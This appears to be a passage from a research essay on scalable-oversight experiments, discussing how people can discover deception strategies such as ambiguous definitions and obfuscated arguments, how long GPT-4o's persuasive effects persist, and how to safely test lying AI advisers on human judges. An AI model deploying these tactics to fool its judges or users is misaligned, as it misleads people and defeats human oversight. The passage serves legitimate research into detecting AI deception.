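A claims lawyer who has spent years hearing customers misread the same policy exclusion may know which false reading will seem natural to them. A model may answer legal questions as well as the lawyer but have had less exposure to that mistake. A person could choose the misreading and have the model write the argument for it.

People can also find strategies that a model doesn't try. A model's 200 lies may all be variations on a few approaches, and more samples won't necessarily add a new one. In the physics debates at OpenAI, people looking for ways around the rules came up with ambiguous definitions and obfuscated arguments. Once someone has found such a strategy, researchers can describe it to a model and test it on hundreds of questions.

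### Deceiving the judges

Better liars leave more participants believing something false. Costello and colleagues warned participants in the consent form that the information they received might be inaccurate. The correction they gave afterwards brought belief below its starting level, but they measured this immediately after the correction.

Without a correction, the effects could last. In the political experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on people's opinions remained a month later. Costello and colleagues also found that hearing the case for one conspiracy theory raised belief in others, so a correction limited to the original claims might miss some of the effect.

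Warning judges that the adviser may lie needn't spoil an oversight experiment, since their job is to decide whether to believe the adviser. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* told the model judging consultancies that the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time and might lie. Human judges can be given the same warning. They could be harmed if they went on believing a false answer about a vaccine, but not one about a spaceship in a short story, so it is safest to test the strongest liars on fiction. However, the liars' success there may not predict how well they would do on subjects people already have opinions about.
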